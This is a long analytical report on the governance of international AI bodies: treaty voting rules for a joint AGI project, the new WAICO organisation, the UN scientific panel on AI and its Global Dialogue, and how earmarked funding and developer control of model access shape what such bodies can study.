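Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing which company develops AGI, setting limits on the AI's values, deciding when to deploy a model, and amending the treaty. In the main proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means the United States and at least five others. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this condition.

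The draft does not specify whether companies' non-voting shares count toward the total used to calculate voting percentages, which could determine whether the United States can take major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23 percent reserved for later members, at most 77 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 percent, enough to take every major decision by itself. If the treaty counted the non-voting shares in the total, the United States would need 14.7 more points, almost everything the other founders own together.

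The AGI draft's list of major decisions includes neither the budget nor the appointment of a head. The United States could therefore adopt the budget with its own votes, which it could not do in 1964 in Intelsat, the body on which the draft is modelled.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for leaving development to one or more companies with shareholders in many countries, which would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project if AGI arrived soon. Foreign investors could buy a stake without waiting for governments to agree on vote shares. But their stake would be worth little if the host government seized the company, so the model includes measures to reduce that risk. Both designs have to stop the host country from keeping the technology for itself.

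### Would the leader give up control afterwards?

Forethought's draft is also an interim agreement. Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. So the United States might have to renegotiate its majority after the project had already built AGI.

Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States accepted a much smaller vote in 1971, when the conference settled the text, even though it was still well ahead. France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their regional satellite in 1974, and the European Space Agency's Ariane launcher arrived only in 1979. A written promise and the wish for international goodwill apparently had some influence on the American decision.

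The United States had reasons to give up later influence over Intelsat that might not apply to AGI. All sides expected its lead to shrink. It needed other countries to permit ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies. It had already secured the early decision it cared about most, a system of geostationary satellites that could serve poorer countries and the US military. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

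Suppose the project is worth 100 to the United States on the interim terms and 80 on revised terms that share control more widely. The United States could block an amendment with its own votes, so it would keep the interim terms unless its partners credibly threatened to leave. Building AGI alone would be worth only 60, because the United States depends on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, so faced with that threat it would be better off accepting the revised terms. Once the project has built AGI and the United States has enough chips to run it, going alone might be worth 95, and the United States would refuse the revised terms despite the threat.

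MacAskill's proposal addresses this by making it harder for the United States to proceed alone. Half of the project's data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for them. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require two-thirds of them to agree. If these controls worked, the allies would still have something to bargain with after AGI arrived. The controls would also create new vetoes, especially if a single government could use the switches to stop the project.

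The draft treaty includes the split of computing power between countries but mentions neither kill switches nor encrypted models. It also sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Under these terms, the United States probably would not accept a revision that took real control away from it. Intelsat is too different to be evidence against this, because nobody in Intelsat had to give back a decisive technology.

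### WAICO

A year after China proposed WAICO, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) that the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries.

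Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records these signatures, which bring the total to at least 37. Countries that have signed may still have to ratify under their own laws.

According to the ministry, WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's account covers the organisation's aims, seat and signatories, but not who proposes decisions, how members vote, who appoints the head, who pays or how a member leaves. It also does not mention any power to inspect or test frontier models.

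A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. They gave each up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO received one point, and they noted that the proposal had not yet defined who would pay or who would decide. The score is out of date, because the signing has since provided a founding agreement and a first group of members, but it shows how few of these features were in place shortly before governments signed.

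Guey and colleagues also found that no established multilateral body in their sample combined three features of WAICO: it was open to any sovereign state, it did not test applicants' political values, and it gave priority to development. These features do not determine who would control WAICO. If 37 members had equal votes, China would hold less than 3 percent of them. If votes were proportional to contributions, as in Forethought's draft, and China paid half the budget, it would hold half the votes. A consensus rule would give every member a veto. The headquarters could be in Shanghai under any of these rules, so China's role as host is not evidence that it controls the decisions.

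### The case for and against great-power control

The argument for giving the United States and China special powers starts from their lead in frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect the next competitor to catch up within perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. An agreement therefore has to include both, and neither is likely to let other countries decide what its companies may build. Each could refuse to comply or leave, so a formal veto would give them little power they would not have anyway.

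Fewer vetoes also make decisions easier. If each member had a 5 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, a council of two would reach consensus 90 percent of the time and a body of 37 only 15 percent of the time. This comparison overstates the smaller council's advantage, because the United States and China are rivals and each is more likely to object to the other's proposals than a typical member would be.

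However, the United States and China each hold a veto, so a new government in either country could refuse to approve a budget or a Director-General and leave the other members with an agency that could not operate. The veto over inspections is more troubling because it protects the two countries most able to build the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

Countries without a vote would still have to declare their chip clusters, restrict their researchers and accept amendments they had not approved. They could face sanctions or attack if they stayed outside and pursued AI on their own. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, objects to "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries". Yao's team works at Fudan University in Shanghai and supports China's wider programme, which includes WAICO. The objection applies equally to a council where China holds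 one of two seats.

Some of the excluded governments also control parts of the chip supply chain that the designs depend on. Forethought makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The US-China draft gives them no vote, even though monitoring new chips would require their cooperation. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but neither design gives it a vote at the start. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, although it could apply to join later. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party to the treaty, as it does for nuclear material.

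A veto over new obligations may be necessary to get both great powers to join. They have a weaker claim to veto functions they have already agreed to. The US-China draft could let last year's budget continue during a dispute, or allow an inspection to go ahead unless both governments opposed it. Either change would keep the body operating without imposing new limits on anyone. Washington and Beijing might refuse these terms, especially if inspectors could enter a military site over one government's objection. States have accepted a way around deadlock before, in Intelsat's 60-day rule, but that rule favoured the strongest member.

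## Who decides what a scientific panel studies

Governments settled much of what the UN's scientific panel on AI can study when they passed the resolution that created it and voted in its members. But no government approves the panel's reports, and neither the United States nor China has a veto over it.

Getting from a subject to a policy takes five decisions. Somebody chooses the questions, somebody chooses the authors, the authors judge the evidence, somebody approves the summary for ministers, and somebody draws conclusions about what to do. Suppose a government doesn't want a study of whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make cyberattacks easier. It could keep the question out of the work plan, push for sceptical authors, or insist on milder wording in the summary. A researcher could detect milder wording by comparing drafts, but excluding a question,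 like other gatekeeping, leaves no evidence.

### A broad mandate with one large exclusion

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote according to the UN's record. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also write thematic briefs on subjects it considers necessary, set up working groups and consult outside experts. Its members therefore choose their own questions within three very broad headings.

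The panel may not study military topics, and this limit grew stricter as governments negotiated. A United Nations draft from June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel. A later June draft confined the resolution itself to non-military AI. In July, the next draft extended the limit to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the General Assembly adopted that wording.

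As a result, no government has to block a study of autonomous weapons each time someone suggests one. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out military applications, including military misuse of chemical and biological technologies, but covers misuse by non-state actors. The same model might help a terrorist or an army laboratory develop a pathogen, but the panel may assess only the terrorist's use of it. Elsewhere at the UN, governments have put off discussing rules for AI-based weapons until 2028, according to a November 2026 report by 72news.ru, which cited the newspaper *Vzglyad*.

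The panel's duty to synthesise "existing research" also limits what it can study, though less obviously. It does no experiments, and the resolution gives it no right to see companies' data. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that industry funds much AI research, and that this favours commercial applications over the study of social effects. If a company never studies how its chatbot affects teenagers, or never publishes what it finds, the panel has less to synthesise. This can happen without anyone lobbying the panel, and it is the kind of undirected bias that critics of Bachrach and Baratz wanted to distinguish from deliberate control.

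The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, its environmental costs and whether existing governance instruments work. It can point out these gaps, but its mandate does not allow it to commission studies to fill them.

### One list of forty names

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people for the 40 seats.

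The resolution directed him to weigh expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The requirements constrain the overall mix more than the choice of individuals. With about 65 applicants per seat, the reviewers could have assembled many different panels that met these conditions.

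Governments had much less choice. They received exactly as many names as there were seats, so the proposal resembled the take-it-or-leave-it budgets that Romer and Rosenthal studied. A government that disliked some of the names still had reason to vote yes if it preferred this panel to a delay. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as Shorouk News (2026) reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, complained that the selection had been opaque. A more open selection would not have answered her other complaint, that the UN was exceeding its mandate by having such a panel at all.

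Most governments also wanted to protect the panel from technology companies. Oweke doubts that they succeeded, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Barring such people would remove a conflict of interest, but the panel would lose some of the people who know most about unpublished systems. United Nations University (2025) compared the panel with the IPCC and similar bodies, and recommended using private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

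The resolution relies on disclosure instead of a ban. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution requires the UN to publish the voluntary donations on which the panel depends, but not these declarations. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) calls for individual, itemised disclosure, arguing that climate scientists had to earn public trust through transparency. This would be a modest change, since members must already declare the information.

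### How forty experts became one text

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online before releasing its preliminary report on 1 July (United Nations, 2026). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The panel's members had few rules to work from. Oweke recounts that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. It does not specify who writes the rules of procedure, how members vote, how drafts are reviewed or how dissent is recorded.

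In the preliminary report, the members claim "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. Tech Policy Press objects that the panel smoothed over disagreements it was supposed to document. That duty comes from the panel's own account of its mandate, since the resolution asks only for synthesis and analysis. The criticism still has merit, because readers can see from the seven gaps where the members think evidence is weak, but not whether 39 of them or 25 supported a disputed sentence. No government approved the text, so keeping governments out does not by itself make disagreements visible.

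Three people from United Nations University helped edit and draft the report, and nine officials from bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. These are real protections, but people who prepare a text on a three-month deadline can influence it without giving anyone instructions.

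According to Oweke, governments anticipated this problem. UN agencies compete for AI mandates and donors, so governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They also did not want to put the secretariat in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and eight of his staff work in it, though other agencies take part.

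This might matter, for example, where the panel's report calls for more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". The UN would gain from such a platform, and readers cannot see who proposed the sentence. The panel may well have reached this view on the merits, and nothing suggests that UN staff pressed for it.

In the same passage, the panel comes close to the limit on policy advice when it writes that a balanced approach to governance would combine binding law with voluntary codes and technical standards. This does not tell any government to pass a law, but it does more than describe evidence. The resolution does not specify who decides when the panel has become prescriptive, so for now the panel's members judge this themselves.

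### How the Global Dialogue sets its agenda

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others that lasts up to two days. Each year the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary. The resolution lists seven subjects for them to work from, including safe systems, human rights and open-source models, but they decide how much attention each one gets.

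The panel must present its annual report at the Dialogue. Governments do not have to answer it or adopt its findings, and the co-chairs do not have to build their programme around it. If the panel warned mainly about AI agents, the co-chairs could still devote most of the discussion to training and computing power for poorer countries. Delegations had only five days to read the report before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

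Governments can also influence the panel. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear members' views, and the panel has promised to consider the outcomes of the Dialogue. It also says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution contains no procedure for a single member state to set such a task, but a majority could do so by passing another resolution.

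The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Their job is harder than that of the first co-chairs because they must lead negotiations on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij suggests using the panel's findings to guide these talks. He notes that the first co-chairs reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

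In the same review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue unchanged. The panel members' three-year appointments run until February 2029, so governments could rewrite the mandate about 17 months before those appointments end. They would be judging the panel on its preliminary report, some thematic briefs and probably one full report.

### The safety report and the climate panel

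The International AI Safety Report limits government involvement in another way. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the first AI summit, in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Work on the second edition began within weeks, and it came out in February 2026.

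Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair makes the final decision on who joins the writing group. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include researchers from Oxford University, the evaluation company Apollo Research and the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, which the secretariat forms with the countries concerned. The panel's members comment on drafts, and the secretariat collects these comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

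The British government chose the chair, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, which handles everyone else's objections. This arrangement is fast, and the chair's authority over the writers limits what the host can do. But the safety report has no equivalent of the UN resolution's request for an annual report, so another edition depends on its sponsors' willingness to commission one.

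Because Bengio has a role in both projects, agreement between them also carries less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups. For example, the UN panel cites the 2026 safety report when it warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

In climate science, the IPCC gives governments a much larger role at the start and end of an assessment. According to Oweke, they help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence and write the reports in between. A plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure. Governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence that every author supports.

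An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, which also gives governments a say in questions and summaries, takes about three. Oweke defends long cycles because they leave time for extensive review, though he notes that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. His account is good evidence that approval can be slow and contentious, but weak evidence about whether it softens the text, because he does not measure how the text changes. To measure this, a researcher would need to compare the authors' last draft with the approved summary sentence by sentence, and separate political concessions from the many edits that only make a sentence clearer or more accurate.

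### What Oxford proposed and what governments adopted

Governments considered a middle course for AI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was a response to the UN's first draft from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It proposed that a council of states approve the annual report by a two-thirds vote instead of consensus, so that the panel could keep to a yearly schedule.

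| Matter | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | An elected council of 40 states approves the experts and the annual report | The General Assembly appoints the members and hears updates, but approves no report |
| Experts | A committee of 15 to 20, plus four working groups of 15 to 20 | One panel of 40 |
| Terms | Two years, renewable | Three years |
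| Subjects | Four fixed groups: capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, sustainable development | Opportunities, risks and impacts; the panel sets up groups as needed |
| Outside ties | No current ties to industry or government on the committee; up to three people with industry or civil society ties in each group | Disclosure of interests; no UN employees |
| Dissent | Any council state may add a footnote | No rule |

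The adopted panel has weaker ties to governments and stronger ties to companies than the Oxford version. The Oxford rules would have kept the panel's four members who work at US technology firms off the central committee, but would have let them join a working group.

Fixed working groups would have protected some subjects, because no chair could have dropped accessibility or sustainable development, which many poorer countries care about more than catastrophic risk. But the four groups reflect what seemed important in early 2025. The preliminary report has seven domains, including one on culture, personal autonomy and child safety, and the panel plans a separate brief on AI and children. The impacts group could have taken on these subjects, but they would have competed there with jobs, privacy and climate.

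The proposed voting rule is clever but has a gap. The experts' text stands unless 27 of the 40 council members vote to change it. A state that cannot find 26 allies may still record its objection in a footnote, which leaves the finding intact and shows readers who disagreed. But adopting the whole report also takes 27 votes, so any 14 states could block adoption, and Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. If the experts could publish anyway, the report would lose only the council's endorsement. Otherwise, 14 states could demand changes to a paragraph in exchange for their votes, even though they would have too few votes to amend it directly.

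### The November 2026 vote

In November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57.

The draft has 13 points. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations. The draft calls for wider access for developing countries and for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. None of these points would change who writes the panel's reports or give governments the right to approve them.

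Much of the opposition was about timing and procedure. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks had begun. If that process is the 2027 review, this is a dispute over agenda control. Once the General Assembly has endorsed language on monopolies and access, supporters can treat it as the starting point for the "common understandings", and opponents have to argue for removing it.

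The United States had a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. Dmitry Chumakov, its deputy UN ambassador, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions.

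Brazil, India and China were among the 79 countries that voted for the draft, but not all 79 were enthusiastic about Russia's aims. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate fully in the second Dialogue.

Sources differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes reports 47, citing the UN's press release, while Sputnik and other Russian outlets report 42. The UN's figure deserves more weight, but EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions for a trade vote at the same session, so it may have confused the two. Abstentions do not affect the result. The vote probably took place on 24 November, as Russia's UN mission stated, because Sputnik reported the result while it was still that day in New York.

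European governments supported the panel's members in February but opposed the Russian draft in November, which was not a second vote on whether to have a panel. Still, the change from 117–2 to 79–57 shows how little agreement the co-chairs of the second Dialogue have to work with. Of those voting yes or no in November, 58 percent supported the draft. If Oxford's council of 40 had split the same way over a report, about 23 states would have approved it, four short of two-thirds.

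The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Every UN member also sits on the Second Committee, so the Assembly is unlikely to reverse the committee's decision unless the sponsors change the text or many of the countries that abstained vote for or against it.

### Acceptance, delay and softening

Approval by governments is attractive mainly because it commits them. A minister whose delegation has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it as foreign propaganda a year later. Oweke argues that scientific bodies need this political legitimacy as well as credible science, and that complete isolation from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policy.

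It is less clear which governments a right to approve the panel's text would have won over in this case. Developing countries wanted a stronger link between governments and the panel, and Western governments refused. Most developing countries that voted in February supported the panel anyway. The United States did not, objecting to the UN's involvement in AI governance and to bodies that authoritarian states might influence. A right of approval would have given those states more influence over the text, so it would have done little to reassure the United States.

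A consensus rule could make the panel's reports much less candid. In the preliminary report, the panel estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. It also warns that such concentration could help authoritarian rule and weaken democratic accountability. Under a consensus rule, either country could have refused to agree until the sentence referred only to "several countries", and the warning might have been removed. This is a prediction based on the rule and the two governments' interests, since no government had the chance to demand such changes.

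Delay depends more on the length of the whole reporting cycle than on approval. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.7 during an extra three months for approval, and by a factor of more than 1,000 over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, if the trend lasted that long. An annual report could therefore remain useful despite an approval stage, provided that stage was kept short.

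With a fixed date, a government that does not want a report can ask for larger concessions as the Dialogue approaches, because governments that want one have more to lose if there is none. Approval would work better if the experts' text were published on schedule whether or not governments agreed to it, with objections in the signed footnotes that Morse and colleagues suggest. Governments could then dispute a finding in public but could not delay or dilute it.

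Governments have a stronger case for a say over the questions. They know which decisions they face, and 40 experts may overlook a subject that matters greatly to a small or poor country. The General Assembly could let any group of, say, ten members put a question to the panel and require a published answer, even if the answer is that no good evidence exists. Members could then add items to the agenda, but nobody could use the rule to remove them. The rule could also overload the panel, which meets mostly online and has a small staff. The panel would therefore need a yearly limit on questions, and somebody would have to decide which ones to take first.

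## How funding steers priorities

The UN's scientific panel chooses its own questions, but it relies on voluntary donations, so donors may influence what it has the staff and time to study. A donor who pays for one programme and not another changes what a body does without proposing or blocking a text.

Members owe assessed contributions, or dues, under an agreed scale. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the United Nations calculates the WHO's scale mainly from each country's GDP, and the WHO's assembly approves it every two years. Members attach no conditions to this money, so the WHO can spend it according to the budget that the assembly adopts.

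A donor making an unrestricted voluntary contribution decides how much to give but lets the secretariat choose which parts of the approved budget need it most. This gives the secretariat more discretion, although it has to keep the donor willing to give again.

When a donor earmarks a contribution, the donor chooses what the body may spend it on. The WHO distinguishes two degrees of earmarking. "Specified" money funds a detailed project under conditions agreed with the donor. "Thematic" money is for a broader subject, within which a committee of senior managers allocates it.

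### A budget of 100 units

Suppose an international AI body has an annual budget of 100 units. Members pay 30 in assessed contributions. Donors give the other 70, earmarking 60 for programmes that widen access to AI and 10 for research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The assembly wants to split the budget evenly between the two, but even if it puts all 30 assessed units into the research, the research gets only 40 and access gets 60.

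Even that assumes the body has no running costs. If its director, lawyers and auditors cost 20 units and no donor will pay for them, only 20 units are left for the research.

An earmark changes the result only if it exceeds what the assembly would have spent on that programme without it. If members paid 70 units and donors gave 30 for access, the assembly could still split the budget evenly by adding 20 to access and spending 50 on the research. In the original budget, the access donors give 60 units, but the assembly would have spent only 50 on access. Another 20 unrestricted units would allow an even split of 60 each. Persuading the access donors to release 10 of their units from the earmark would allow an even split of 50 each.

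Now suppose a government that gives 40 of the 100 units leaves. The body has 60 left, but the assembly's options depend on which kind of money it has lost:

| What the departing government paid | Assessed money left | Earmarked for access | Earmarked for loss of control | Closest to an even split (access / loss of control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for access | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 / 30 |
| 10 assessed, 30 for access | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 / 30 |
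| 20 assessed, 10 for each programme | 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 / 10 |

In the first two cases the assembly gets its even split, though funding for the research falls from 40 units to 30. In the last case the research loses three-quarters of its funding and access loses a sixth. Dues do little to protect a neglected subject if one member pays most of them.

### Full budgets with empty programmes

The WHO has had this problem on a much larger scale. By March 2025 it had raised or expected 96 percent of its $4.97 billion base budget for 2024–25, which covers its regular programmes but not polio eradication or emergency appeals. Yet *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) forecast that the WHO would be $317 million short of what it needed to pay its existing staff. Donors had specified how most of the money was to be used, so the WHO could not move it to cover the shortfall.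 Assessed contributions made up 19 percent of the funding, overhead charges 14 percent and unrestricted voluntary contributions 9 percent.

The WHO's work on universal health coverage had 108 percent of its approved budget, while its work on health emergencies had 62 percent. Members had approved both budgets, so the gap roughly measures how far funding differed from the priorities they had set together.

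Donors may not have caused all of the gap. The WHO gave 38 percent of its flexible money for technical work to improving access to essential health services, which ended up with 111 percent of its budget. It gave 2 percent to protecting people from financial hardship, which ended up with 44 percent. The WHO explains that access to services has a high priority and the largest technical budget. Some of the money may also have filled regional gaps, since the Americas had only 67 percent of their budget for access. But headquarters had 172 percent of its access budget and still gave access about a third of its flexible technical money. Managers could apparently have corrected part of the imbalance, unless they needed that money for staff whom no donor would pay.

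Some of the WHO's priorities have remained underfunded. Early in 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, listed emergency preparedness, antimicrobial resistance and climate resilience among them, according to the UN. By October the WHO had secured 95 percent of the resources for its current two-year budget, but he still spoke of "pockets of poverty", as Anews' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026) reported. Other UN bodies face similar pressure. ACABQ (2025), the committee that advises the UN on budgets, heard that funding across the development system was becoming more fragmented, earmarked and short-term.

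### The attempt to raise dues

In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps to 50 percent of its core budget by 2030–31. Dues had covered 16 percent of the approved budget in 2020–21, according to WHO (2025). Members have since approved two increases of 20 percent. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* reported that the second adds about $180 million over two years. In WHO (2026), Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked members to approve the final three increases, starting in May 2027.

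After the United States announced its exit, the WHO expected $887 million in dues for 2024–25. The $180 million increase would bring dues to about $1.07 billion, a quarter of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27. The same dues would have been a fifth of the $5.3 billion the WHO originally planned, so part of the rise in their share comes from the smaller budget. If each of the three remaining increases were also 20 percent, dues would reach about $1.84 billion, or 44 percent of the $4.2 billion budget.

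Members also have to pay what they owe. In May 2026 the WHO's collection rate was 70 percent, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* gives a more pessimistic picture. It puts the assessed share at 17 percent but does not state the total on which that share is based, so the figure may not be comparable with the 50 percent target. It also reports that specified (earmarked) funds now make up 91 percent of voluntary contributions. The assembly may gain little control from higher assessed contributions if donors also attach more conditions to their voluntary ones.

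These donors include many of the governments that vote for flexible funding. At the 2026 assembly, the European Union acknowledged that balancing the two kinds of money is "also a responsibility of Member States" (*WHA79*). A government has one vote among more than 190 on how the WHO spends its dues, but it can choose exactly what an earmarked gift pays for and show its parliament the result. Higher dues would also be expensive. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and a candidate to lead the WHO, wants dues to cover more than half the budget, which on the figures above would cost members about another $1 billion every two years. In CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, he called the extra cost "not a big number".

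### Who pays for AI bodies

The UN's AI panel may not depend on donations alone. In its proposed budget for 2026, the UN sought additional resources for the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which supplies eight of the staff in the panel's secretariat. If the regular budget pays these eight people, all UN members help fund the panel through their dues. The panel would then depend less on individual donors, but its funding would still not be secure, because the UN warned in the same proposal that its work in 2026 would depend on how much cash it had.

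Philanthropists could pay for an international AI body before governments agree on one. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a gift in the tens of millions of dollars to fund such a body for three years. The body would bring together 50 to 60 full-time experts to help governments write compatible AI laws, coordinate technical standards and support research in the public interest. It could pass to the UN after three years or sooner.

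The budget looks small for these tasks. A gift of $45 million would provide $250,000 a year for each of 60 experts, including travel and offices. Yet Harris and Deb also want the institution to build a global version of a planned US programme that would give researchers computing power and data. They suggest requiring companies to reserve some of their capacity for vetted researchers, but the institution could not compel them to do so.

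Their main precedent is Ted Turner's $1 billion gift to the UN in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues to protest inefficiency. Turner's money went through a separate foundation, and the UN set up its own fund to govern how it used the money, with an advisory board chaired by the Deputy Secretary-General. Turner could choose broad causes, while UN officials kept some control over the projects.

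Harris and Deb also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the WHO $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the $893 million from the United States. They present this as greatly expanding what the WHO could do, but it also made a foundation with no vote in the assembly one of the WHO's most important funders. They accept that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and call for checks on funders, but leave their design largely open. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he has both experience of how foundations work and a reason to think well of them.

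Because of the three-year limit, staff would need either the UN or the original donor to take on their salaries in the third year. If the UN hesitated, staff would have reason to choose projects the donor liked, even if the first grant came with no conditions.

### Computing time, staff and models

Companies can also contribute in kind, by providing computing time, access to their models or staff on loan. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how a few companies and countries control most of the infrastructure for advanced AI, and cite an estimate that training a prominent model will cost $1 billion by 2027. Testing a model costs far less than training one, but a joint laboratory building frontier systems might depend heavily on donated computing power.

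A body with enough cash can usually replace donated computing time, because several companies sell it. It can also hire its own experts instead of using seconded staff, though they may not know a particular system as well. A seconded engineer who will return to a developer next year has reason not to suggest a study that would embarrass that developer. The body can use the engineer's knowledge but keep them out of decisions about their employer.

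Model access is harder to replace. Anyone can pay to use a public model, but a serious test may need an unreleased version or one with its safety filters switched off, which only the developer can supply. The developer can also decide how long the testers have, which tools they may connect and whether it must approve their report before publication. The developer's government may interrupt access too, as the US government did for a time with Britain's AI Security Institute.

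Suppose the body with 100 units spends 40 on loss-of-control research and 60 on access. A developer lets it use a new model for medical advice in poorer countries but refuses to provide the unfiltered version that the safety researchers need, so they spend their 40 units on older models. The accounts show the same split as before, although nobody at the body has tested the newest model for loss of control. By refusing, the developer has steered the research as effectively as an earmark would, without giving any money.

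### When earmarking helps, and how to limit it

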